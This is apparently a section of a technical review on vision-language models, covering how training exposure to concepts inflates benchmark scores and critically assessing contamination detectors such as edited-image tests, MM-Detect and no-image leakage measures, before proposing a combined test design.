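A VLM's image encoder may distinguish zebras from horses, and its language model may contain information about zebras, but the VLM still has to link the image features to that information. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested whether a VLM can make this link for a concept missing from its fine-tuning data. They trained three versions of LLaVA-1.5, leaving five different everyday concepts out of the data for each, 15 in total, including zebra, pizza, umbrella, violin and volcano. They also trained two small models without five concepts, one to write captions and the other to match images with text.

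The researchers replaced LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder with one trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. CLIP is trained on captioned images, so it would already have linked pictures of zebras with the word "zebra" during pretraining.

The researchers removed a training example if its text contained the concept's name, or if a separate CLIP model found its image similar enough to a description of the concept, such as "a photo of a zebra". The second rule removes images of zebras that a caption wrongly calls giraffes. Together the rules removed at most 9% of the data. For the test, the researchers collected about 100 photographs of each concept and checked them by hand. LLaVA and the captioning model counted as detecting a concept if they named it. The matching model had to pick the right text from 1,000 ImageNet classes.

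| Model | Detection without the concepts (95% interval) | Detection with the full data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Small matching model | 3.8% (0.2% to 9.2%) | 81.0% (47.3% to 99.4%) |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% (0.0% to 3.0%) | 84.0% (57.9% to 98.6%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.5% (11.9% to 32.8%) | 87.3% (80.0% to 94.1%) |

LLaVA's language model could still answer text questions about the missing concepts, and its encoder came from an accurate classifier of the same classes. The complete model sometimes described an object without naming it, such as by calling a pizza a round pie with a crust. In most of the published failures, though, it named something else, such as a giraffe for a zebra, oranges for bananas or a kite for an umbrella. Because only the name counted, the 21.5% may somewhat understate how much the model recognised. It might have had little trouble with a multiple-choice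 question offering "zebra" and "bus". In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, listing a few possible names greatly helped LLaVA-1.5.

Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure by the different ways in which image and language models arrange concepts. Suppose the connecting module is a linear map T that has to turn each concept's image vector vᵢ into its text vector wᵢ. One map can do this for every concept only if each linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors:

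if a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ = 0, then a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ = 0

For example, the image vector for a zebra might equal the vector for a horse plus the vector for stripes. A module that has learned "horse" and "stripes" will then map the zebra's image vector to the sum of the text vectors for those two words. The language model can interpret the result as "zebra" only if its own vector for "zebra" is close to that sum.

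To see whether such relations carry over, the researchers tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Every text model ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. More complex connecting modules hardly helped the small captioning model, which detected the missing concepts at most 2.2% of the time.

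The researchers compared these models with ones trained on the full data, but did not include a control with an equal amount of other data removed. This hardly affects the main result, since removing 9% of the examples at random would not cut detection from 87% to 22%. The missing control matters more for a follow-up check, in which a stricter image filter roughly halved LLaVA's detection rate. The researchers take this as a possible sign that the first filter missed some pictures of the concepts. But a stricter filter also removes more pictures that only resemble the concept, such as horses, and losing those could also lower detection.

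At first the researchers filtered out "toothbrush" but missed "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 examples that remained made LLaVA detect toothbrushes much more often. In a seen-unseen test, a search that misses 20 examples could therefore count a concept as unseen even though the model has learned to name it.

The 66-point effect on LLaVA is probably larger than one would find with its usual CLIP encoder or on a multiple-choice benchmark.

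#### Concepts missing from the encoder's training

Boppana, Yun and colleagues did the reverse in *Multimodal Concept Mapping*, withholding some colours, shapes and sizes from the image encoder's pretraining and then including all of them in fine-tuning. The images were simple computer-generated shapes. The names of the new concepts were replaced with arbitrary tokens so that the language model couldn't rely on what it had already learned. Accuracy was much lower on the concepts introduced in fine-tuning, although it improved when the encoder was also trained at that stage.

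This suggests that a concept can count as seen in the fine-tuning set and still be poorly learned because the encoder lacks it. However, Boppana and colleagues trained the model on several kinds of question about the old concepts but only on full descriptions of the new ones, so unfamiliar question types may explain part of the difference.

### Choosing what the model trains on

Bai and colleagues selected small training sets from LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data for each benchmark, rather than removing concepts. They chose examples with either concepts or skills similar to the benchmark's, comparing concepts using the images' CLIP vectors and skills using descriptions that GPT-4o wrote from the questions. All the training sets for a given budget were the same size, and randomly selected sets served as the control.

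| Benchmark | Share of the list used | Random (average of three runs) | Similar concepts | Similar skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 5% | 28.4 ± 0.7 | 30.2 | 28.6 |
| VizWiz | 10% | 28.8 ± 1.1 | 29.2 | 30.8 |
| OK-VQA | 5% | 45.2 ± 0.7 | 43.2 | 50.8 |
| OK-VQA | 10% | 49.5 ± 1.3 | 50.7 | 51.9 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that some benchmarks mainly reward familiar concepts and others familiar skills. The VizWiz results support this only weakly, because concept selection beat skill selection by 1.6 points with 5% of the data but lost by 1.6 points with 10%. They ran each selected setting only once. If those runs vary as much as the runs on randomly selected data, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1 point at 5% (√2 × 0.7) and 1.6 points at 10%, so both VizWiz differences could be due to chance.

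The 7.6-point advantage of skill selection on OK-VQA at 5% is much too large for that, but it may not be due to skills alone. LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning list includes 9,000 examples from OK-VQA's training set, and a search for similar questions would tend to find them. The model would then also have been trained on the benchmark's question style and answer format.

Selecting training examples by both concept and skill did not consistently beat selecting by only one of them. Either method alone could be far better than random selection when the data came from ALLaVA, a larger and noisier collection of 1.2 million examples. With 2.5% of that collection, the VizWiz score was 21.0 for random selection, 31.1 for similar concepts and 30.5 for similar skills. Here, similarity to the benchmark mattered much more than whether the similarity was in concepts or skills.

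#### Controlling which classes appear in which style

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* controls exposure more tightly. The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on photographs of every object class and varied the drawings they added. They kept the training sets similar in size and tested every model on the same sketches.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
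|---|---|
| nothing | 19.5% |
| sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| clipart, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| the other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| the other styles and sketches of all classes, including the tested ones | 44.3% |

The last two rows show that the effect of training on sketches of the tested classes is 16.2 points. For clipart, the effect is 9.0 points. Every model had trained on photographs of these classes, so the comparisons measure the effect of pretraining on a combination, such as "sketch of a dog". They don't show what would happen if the pretraining data had no dogs at all.

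Training on sketches of other classes gave no benefit, which surprised the researchers. They suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of assigning every sketch to one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them.

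Training on some classes can therefore lower accuracy on others. In a seen-unseen test, this would widen the gap by lowering the score on unseen items, so the product pΔ would overstate how much exposure had raised the published score.

### Withholding different concepts from two models

A crossed design gives both models in a comparison equal amounts of data without a separate control run. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used this design to measure contamination in two language models on text-only tasks. Each of 2,048 programming tasks offered four possible values, and the right one was an arbitrary fact that the model could not work out from the task. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. One adapter learned the facts for half of the tasks and the other learned the rest, so every task had one exposed and one unexposed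 result.

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 (2.78 to 3.66) |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 (5.71 to 8.68) |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 (9.85 to 11.47) |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 (2.97 to 5.56) |

Accuracy without exposure was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so exposure must account for the gains. The gains remained when Singh reworded the tasks (3.21 to 10.31 points) and when he changed the structure of the database or program around the same fact (2.80 to 5.60 points). The sizes of these gains don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because the training data repeated each record 32 times and no general ability could have helped with an arbitrary fact. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

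The same design would suit a VLM. The tester chooses two sets of concepts, C₁ and C₂, with equal numbers of training examples. Model 1 trains on C₁ but not C₂, model 2 trains on C₂ but not C₁, and all their other data is the same. If A₁(C₂) is model 1's accuracy on items about C₂, and so on, the average effect of exposure is

E = ½ × [(A₁(C₁) − A₂(C₁)) + (A₂(C₂) − A₁(C₂))]

Take these invented results:

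| | Items about C₁ | Items about C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, trained on C₁ | 72% | 58% |
| Model 2, trained on C₂ | 60% | 66% |

The effect is E = ½ × (12 + 8) = 10 points. Each difference compares two models on the same items, so it doesn't matter whether C₁ is easier than C₂. A lucky training run also distorts this estimate less than it would a simple comparison. If model 1 scored 2 points higher on everything, the first difference would grow by 2, the second would shrink by 2, and E would stay at 10.

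### Concepts too new or rare to have been in the data

When the training data is secret, a tester can instead choose concepts that the model is unlikely to have trained on. Luo and colleagues attempt this with OODConceptBench, which has 560 concept phrases in seven categories, including fictional, culturally specific and "time-lagged" concepts (those affected by change over time). The images come from web searches and image generators.

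To keep only unusual images, Luo and colleagues compared each one with reference vectors for ImageNet's 1,000 common classes, then with 200 vectors for rarer concepts. They removed images too close to either group, which left 30,752. They did not search any model's training data, so they assume the concepts are new to the models.

Distance from ImageNet is a weak substitute for such a search. As a check, the researchers ran the two filters on 26,032 images of house numbers, and 1,748 passed, even though house numbers are unlikely to be a new concept for a model trained on web images.

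The results also cast doubt on how new the concepts are. On the harder part of the benchmark, the 37 models recognised fictional concepts most often (68.9% on average) and fine-grained objects and textures least often (24.6%). Many fictional things are widely pictured online, and an image generator can probably draw them only because it trained on similar pictures. Low recognition isn't clear evidence that a concept is new, either. Luo and colleagues chose images for the harder part that one CLIP model matched poorly with the concepts shown, so those images would be difficult even if the concepts were common in training data.

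Dates offer a firmer guarantee, because a product that didn't exist when developers collected a model's training data cannot be in that data. Later models can then serve as the exposed group for the same images. From the 2024 models to the 2025 models, recognition on both parts of OODConceptBench rose for time-lagged and fictional concepts and fell for the other five categories. Newer training data could explain the rise for time-lagged concepts, but so could other differences between the models, since the 2025 group consists of four versions of SigLIP2 and the 2024 group of three versions of DFN-CLIP. Each new concept is also useful for only a limited time, because developers may include pictures of it the next time they collect data.

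## Telling memorised answers from learned concepts

Most testers cannot retrain the model whose score they doubt, and a gap between its accuracy on seen and unseen items could have several causes. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), for example, traced patient and slide codes through instruction-tuning sets for models that interpret microscope slides. It found between 92.3% and 100% of the benchmark cases in the training data, and accuracy differed consistently between leaked and clean slides. This comparison is by slide and patient, not by concept. The paper concludes that such benchmarks can't distinguish reasoning about an image from retrieving a memorised one. Testers need new images, edited images or a second model to tell the two apart.

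### Rival explanations of a gap

The table lists four reasons why a model might do better on seen items, and the results each would produce in three further experiments. The reference model is a similar model that did not train on the fine-tuning set in question.

| Explanation | New images of a seen concept | Edited image with a changed answer | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stored the answers | accuracy falls towards the unseen level | accuracy falls, and the old answer often returns | little or no gap |
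| The model learned the concepts in fine-tuning | accuracy stays high | accuracy stays high | little or no gap |
| The seen items are easier | accuracy stays high, unless only the benchmark's own photographs were easy | accuracy stays high if the edited items are equally easy | similar gap |
| The model learned the concepts in pretraining | accuracy stays high | accuracy stays high | similar gap if it shares the pretrained parts |

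New and edited images can reveal memorised answers, but separating the other three explanations requires a reference model. Even with one, difficulty and pretraining are hard to tell apart, because both would also produce a gap in the reference model's scores. Using a reference model with different pretraining data helps only a little, since large web collections mostly share the same common concepts. Training with held-out concepts gives stronger evidence. Several causes can also act at once, so a real model may show part of each pattern.

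### When the gap is zero

A gap of zero has rival explanations too, and some of them involve memorisation.

| Explanation | New images of a seen concept | Edited image with a changed answer | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure made no difference | accuracy unchanged | accuracy unchanged in both groups | no gap |
| Stored answers offset harder seen items | accuracy falls below the unseen level | accuracy falls on seen items only | lower accuracy on seen items |
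| Learned concepts offset harder seen items | accuracy unchanged | accuracy unchanged in both groups | lower accuracy on seen items |
| The "unseen" items leaked elsewhere | accuracy falls, as it does for new images of unseen concepts | accuracy falls in both groups | no gap, but lower accuracy in both groups if it escaped the leak |

Seen items could realistically be harder than unseen ones, as the MindVLM captions showed. Leaks outside the fine-tuning set are also likely, because a search of that set can't find benchmark items that entered during pretraining.

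### Editing the image so that the answer changes

Park and colleagues developed a test for stored answers that needs no access to the training data. It works on multiple-choice questions, in five steps:

1. Pick one of the wrong options at random and make it the new correct answer.
2. Give GPT-4o the image, the question and the new answer, and have it write a detailed description of a scene in which that answer is right.
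3. Extract the outlines of the original photograph and have an image generator draw a new picture that follows both the outlines and the description.
4. Discard every picture in which the question no longer has one clear answer.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on the original and edited items, and flag the model as contaminated if it does worse on the edited ones.

The generator redraws the whole picture, so an "edited" picture keeps its layout, but pixels outside the edited part can change too. Many pictures fail the fourth step, manual filtering, which left 440 of 765 items from RealWorldQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes such as roads, and 495 of 1,500 from MMStar.

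To check the test, Park and colleagues contaminated two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, by fine-tuning them on the benchmarks for one to three passes. They updated all the weights, some of them, or only a small set of added weights (LoRA). The table shows Qwen2-VL's results on RealWorldQA, which cover 294 items because OpenAI's o3 model did the filtering here instead of people.

| Qwen2-VL | Original items | Edited items | Change |
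|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.15% | 74.83% | +0.68 |
| LoRA, three passes | 79.59% | 74.15% | −5.44 |
| All weights, one pass | 80.27% | 58.50% | −21.77 |
| All weights, two passes | 90.82% | 53.40% | −37.42 |
| All weights, three passes | 92.52% | 52.04% | −40.48 |

Only 16.7 points of the 37-point drop after two passes are inflation, measured as the contaminated model's gain over the clean model on the original items. The contaminated model also scored 21.4 points lower than the clean one on the edited items. That loss may come from stored answers, which are wrong there by design, but heavy training on a few hundred questions may also have damaged the model's general ability. Counting how many of the wrong answers match the old answer would help to separate the two causes.

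The LoRA model gained 5 points from the leak but was still almost as accurate as the clean model on the items with edited pictures.

The results also hold for real photographs, not just generated pictures. Park and colleagues used NaturalBench, which pairs real photographs that have different answers to the same question. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on one half of each pair and tested it on the other. After three passes of training on all weights, the model scored 98.6% on the half it had seen and 52.7% on the other, while the clean model scored 65.6% and 65.9%. The test also flagged models that had trained on reworded questions, and models for which RealWorldQA made up only 6.7% of the fine-tuning data.

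### When the edited-image test misleads

#### Edited items that are easier or harder

The rule of flagging any drop assumes that a clean model does at least as well on the edited items as on the originals. This usually holds because edits often make the relevant detail larger or clearer, but making the items easier also makes the test less sensitive. On MMStar, clean LLaVA-1.5 gains 31.5 points from the edits, so contamination could lower a model's score on the edited items by 20 points and still leave it with a net gain.

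A clean model can fail the test if the edited items are harder than the originals. Clean Qwen2-VL passed on the 294 RealWorldQA items by two items. Comparing the tested model's change in score with that of a clean reference model would address both problems, although Park and colleagues consider it an advantage that their test doesn't need a reference model.

#### Small drops

In one experiment, Park and colleagues added RealWorldQA to LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data and trained for one pass, although they call the result pretraining leakage. The model scored 51.82% on the original items and 50.00% on the edited ones, so the test flagged it on a difference of 8 items out of 440. If the model got 100 items right in only one of the two versions, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 10 items. The comparison with the clean model is better evidence, because that model scored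 4.3 points higher on the edited items than on the originals. But the leak had not inflated the score, since the clean model scored 52.05% on the original items.

#### Contamination that also helps on edited items

Park and colleagues also tested free-form answers, using 500 pairs of generated images from the CounterCurate dataset. Clean LLaVA-1.5 scored 72.2% on the original images and 76.9% on the altered versions. After one pass of training on the originals, with all weights updated, it scored 87.7% and 88.9%. The test failed to detect the contamination because the trained model did not score lower on the altered images than on the originals. Training had raised accuracy on the altered images by 12 points even though the model had not trained on them, perhaps by teaching it the expected style of description.

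#### Edits that contradict ordinary knowledge

A model can fail on an edited image because it has learned a concept too rigidly. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) generated 554 pairs of images that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Across 16 VLMs, average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

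In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count. The researchers made the images for this dataset, so the models could not have memorised these pictures and their answers. The models had learned that rabbits have two ears, and output that number without counting. When the researchers blurred everything except the parts to be counted, average accuracy rose by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal contributes to the error.

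*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found the same thing with yes/no questions, such as whether an animal in a picture has four legs. Five VLMs answered correctly for every original image but for only 25% of the altered ones.

A contamination test should edit the image so that one ordinary answer replaces another, such as changing a speed limit from 35 to 45 or a bus from red to blue. An unusual edit, such as giving a puma a fifth leg, tests whether the model looks closely rather than whether its training data was contaminated.

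#### Pictures and questions that don't suit the test

A generated picture may look so different from the original that the model no longer recalls a memorised answer. Park and colleagues found 8 such pictures among their 440 RealWorldQA items and 17 among the 495 from MMStar. The test also fails on questions that common knowledge can answer without the image, because changing the picture and declaring another option correct makes the answer key wrong.

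### MM-Detect's option and caption tests

MM-Detect, from Song and colleagues' study of leaked text and images, changes the text but not the image. For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the options so that the correct one changes position, which detects models that have memorised option letters.

For image captions, MM-Detect hides one important word and asks the model to fill it in, given the image. It then translates the caption into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning, and repeats the test on the new version. A model that has memorised the original wording should do better on the original caption than on the new one.

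Both tests measure the change in accuracy after the text is changed. They also measure the share of items the model got right before the change and wrong after it, as a sign that individual items leaked. This second figure is hard to interpret for weak models, because a model that guesses at random among four options will be right before and wrong after on 1/4 × 3/4 ≈ 19% of items, even with no contamination.

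Song and colleagues also checked their tests on models they had deliberately contaminated. Shuffling the options lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 3.4 points when the fine-tuning data included ScienceQA's test items, but did not lower it for the clean model. When the data included 1,000 captioned images from the NoCaps benchmark, the caption test produced drops of 3.4 to 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the clean model. The drops grew as the share of leaked items rose from 10% to 50% to 100%. Rewording the instructions to the model changed the drop by at most 0.1 points.

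Song and colleagues then tested twelve models on five benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop on ScienceQA, 5.3 points on the training portion and 2.4 on the test set. Many of the other results are too small to mean much. The researchers count a drop of 0.2 points as minor leakage, but that is fewer than three of the 1,340 test questions.

The option test can miss exposure, as InternVL2's results show. The model's developers list ScienceQA among its fine-tuning data, yet shuffling the answer options lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points on the training portion and raised it by 0.8 points on the test set. The model may have learned the content of the answers instead of their positions, or it may have learned the underlying science. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can miss contamination when a model generalises well, and that developers can defeat the option test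 by shuffling options during training.

### Answering without the image

If a question can't be answered without its image, a model that answers it anyway may have memorised it. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MMStar, turned this idea into a measure:

multimodal leakage = max(0, S_no image − S_base)

S_no image is the VLM's score without images, and S_base is the score of the language model it started from. Subtracting S_base from S_no image removes the contribution of questions the language model could already answer, whether from general knowledge or because they had leaked into its own training text. Any remainder should come from training on images and text together.

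One VLM, Sphinx-X-MoE, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its base model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%. The difference, 17.9 points, is the leakage measure. Adding the images raised the VLM's score only to 44.8%. But Mixtral scored low partly because language models often refuse such questions or answer in the wrong format. With two worked examples in the prompt, Mixtral scored 35.1%, which would reduce the leakage measure to 8.5 points.

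#### The stage at which leakage enters

Song and colleagues used the same idea to test whether leakage begins before a VLM has trained on any images. They gave MMStar questions without images to the language models behind several VLMs, and told them to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know. LLaMA2-7B, the base of some LLaVA-type models, got 25.6% right, and five others got between 3.4% and 13.2%.

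Song and colleagues conclude that some contamination may come from the language model's own pretraining. LLaMA2-7B answered 256 of MMStar's 1,000 questions correctly, close to the 24.6% expected from random guessing, but it declined to answer 238. It was right on 34% of the 762 it did answer, which is clearly better than chance. Leaked questions are a plausible explanation because MMStar's questions come from older benchmarks. The result could also reflect general knowledge or wrong options that are easy to rule out.

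They also report that VLMs show more signs of leakage when their language models score higher on this test. But the correlation across the six pairs in their table is only about 0.4, which is weak evidence with so few models.

To check for leakage during multimodal training, they compared each developer's published list of datasets with the benchmarks. Models with known or possible overlap often had larger drops on the caption test, but some with no known overlap had drops too. They conclude overall that leakage can enter at either stage, which is reasonable, but these experiments can't show how much enters at each.

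#### Good guesses without leakage

Models can also learn to answer benchmark questions without the images by training on similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, studied VSI-Bench, a set of questions about rooms filmed on video. They fine-tuned a VLM on 10,000 questions built from the same templates but about other scenes. Its score without the video rose by 18.8 points, almost as much as its score with the video (20.4 points). Although no test question had leaked, the model could use regularities such as the answer "2", which is correct for more than half of the counting questions.

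Brown, Yang and colleagues measure such regularities by dividing a benchmark into five parts, training a text-only model on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every part has served as the test. On VSI-Bench, this training raised the text-only score from 24.7% to 42.7%. On MMMU it made almost no difference (34.2% and 33.6%), yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. The researchers attribute this result mostly to knowledge from pretraining.

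In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example. They fine-tuned a small text-only model on the public training set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The model scored higher on the held-out test set than every leading VLM they compared it with, and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

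The researchers also found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. Accuracy was markedly lower when they told the models that there was no image and asked them to guess, so two testers who word the prompt differently can get different leakage figures from the same model.

A high score without images shows that a benchmark doesn't measure vision well, but it is weak evidence that the model memorised test items. Removing the images is more useful when the tester also splits the questions by whether their concepts appeared in the fine-tuning set. If the model still scores higher on seen concepts than on unseen ones, better recognition of the seen objects can't explain the gap.

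### How consistent the detectors are

Park and colleagues ran several detectors on the models they had contaminated, and the table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 on MMStar. CircularEval is similar to MM-Detect's option test but stricter. It rotates the options and counts an item as correct only if the model answers correctly every time. The middle columns give the change from the original score, and the last column gives accuracy without images.

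| LLaVA-1.5 | Edited images | CircularEval | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +31.5 | −11.7 | 19.4% |
| LoRA, one pass | −8.3 | −23.4 | 26.7% |
| LoRA, two passes | −13.1 | −5.1 | 29.7% |
| LoRA, three passes | −16.2 | +1.2 | 30.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning, one pass | −8.5 | −16.0 | 19.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning, two passes | −11.5 | −26.1 | 26.9% |
| Standard fine-tuning, three passes | −13.7 | −28.7 | 8.7% |

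The edited-image test separates the clean model from all six contaminated ones, and its signal strengthens with every pass. CircularEval's signal weakens with more LoRA training but strengthens with more standard fine-tuning. The gain of 1.2 points is also suspicious, because a model can't get every rotation right more often than it gets the original order right. Accuracy without images rises in most rows, but it falls far below chance after three passes of standard fine-tuning, probably because that model had stopped giving usable answers without images.

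Park and colleagues mark MM-Detect as failing all three of their requirements: working without a clean model, working across training methods, and giving a stronger signal as contamination increases. However, their figures are for related tests and don't show how MM-Detect would have done on the same models.

MM-Detect is useful within its limits. Song and colleagues mixed their leaked items into a normal fine-tuning set, which is closer to an accidental leak than repeated training on the benchmark alone. Their option test doesn't change the picture or the question, so it avoids the problem of edited items being easier. It takes little enough compute to run on any multiple-choice benchmark. A large drop in score is a good reason to investigate a model, but the lack of one doesn't rule out contamination.

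Other detectors have similar problems. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova report that methods built for text-only models work less well on multimodal ones, and that existing test data can contain differences unrelated to training exposure. In the medical audit by Xu and colleagues, two detectors looked convincing until a baseline model gave the same results.

### A proposed test that combines editing with a concept split

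Park and colleagues did not divide their items by concept. Applying an edited-image test separately to seen and unseen concepts would show whether memorised answers explain a gap in scores between the two. None of the studies described here has done this, so the design below is a proposal.

The tester first labels each item as seen or unseen and sets known copies aside. Each remaining item then needs three new versions:

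- a redrawn image with the same answer;
- an edited image with a different, equally ordinary answer;
- a new photograph of the same concept, with the same kind of question.

The redrawn image controls for the effects of the image generator. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses a similar control, in which Gemini redraws existing images without changing the answer. The new answer must also keep the item in its group. If "red" occurs in the fine-tuning set and "purple" doesn't, turning a red bus purple changes a seen item into a partly unseen one.

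The tester runs the tested model and a reference model on every version. For each group g, the estimate of memorisation is

m_g = (redrawn − edited accuracy, tested model) − (redrawn − edited accuracy, reference model)

Here are invented results, in which accuracy on the original photographs equals accuracy on the redrawn ones:

| Model and group | Redrawn, same answer | Edited, new answer | New photographs |
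|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, seen | 80% | 62% | 70% |
| Tested, unseen | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| Reference, seen | 64% | 66% | 64% |
| Reference, unseen | 60% | 62% | 60% |

For seen items, m = (80 − 62) − (64 − 66) = 20 points. For unseen items, m = (62 − 64) − (60 − 62) = 0. The tested model has therefore memorised answers to seen items but not to unseen ones.

The new photographs help divide the original 18-point gap into three parts. The reference model has a 4-point gap, which reflects difficulty or pretraining. The tested model's gap on new photographs is 8 points, so learning the concepts in fine-tuning accounts for another 4. The remaining 10 points come from stored answers. The memorisation estimate is twice as large as this remainder because a stored answer raises accuracy on the redrawn image and lowers it on the edited one.

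If m is large in both groups, the benchmark probably leaked through data outside the fine-tuning set, or the search missed many copies. If m is near zero in both groups but the tested model still has a larger gap than the reference on new photographs, the tested model has learned the seen concepts without storing the answers.

The main obstacle is the small number of unseen items. If the same share of items survives filtering as in RealWorldQA, 800 seen and 200 unseen items shrink to about 460 and 115. If each model gets a quarter of the items right in only one of the two versions, redrawn or edited, and the two models' results are independent, the 95% interval for m is about ±6.5 points for the seen group and ±13 for the unseen group. The test would clearly detect the 20-point effect on seen items, but it could miss a 10-point effect on unseen ones.
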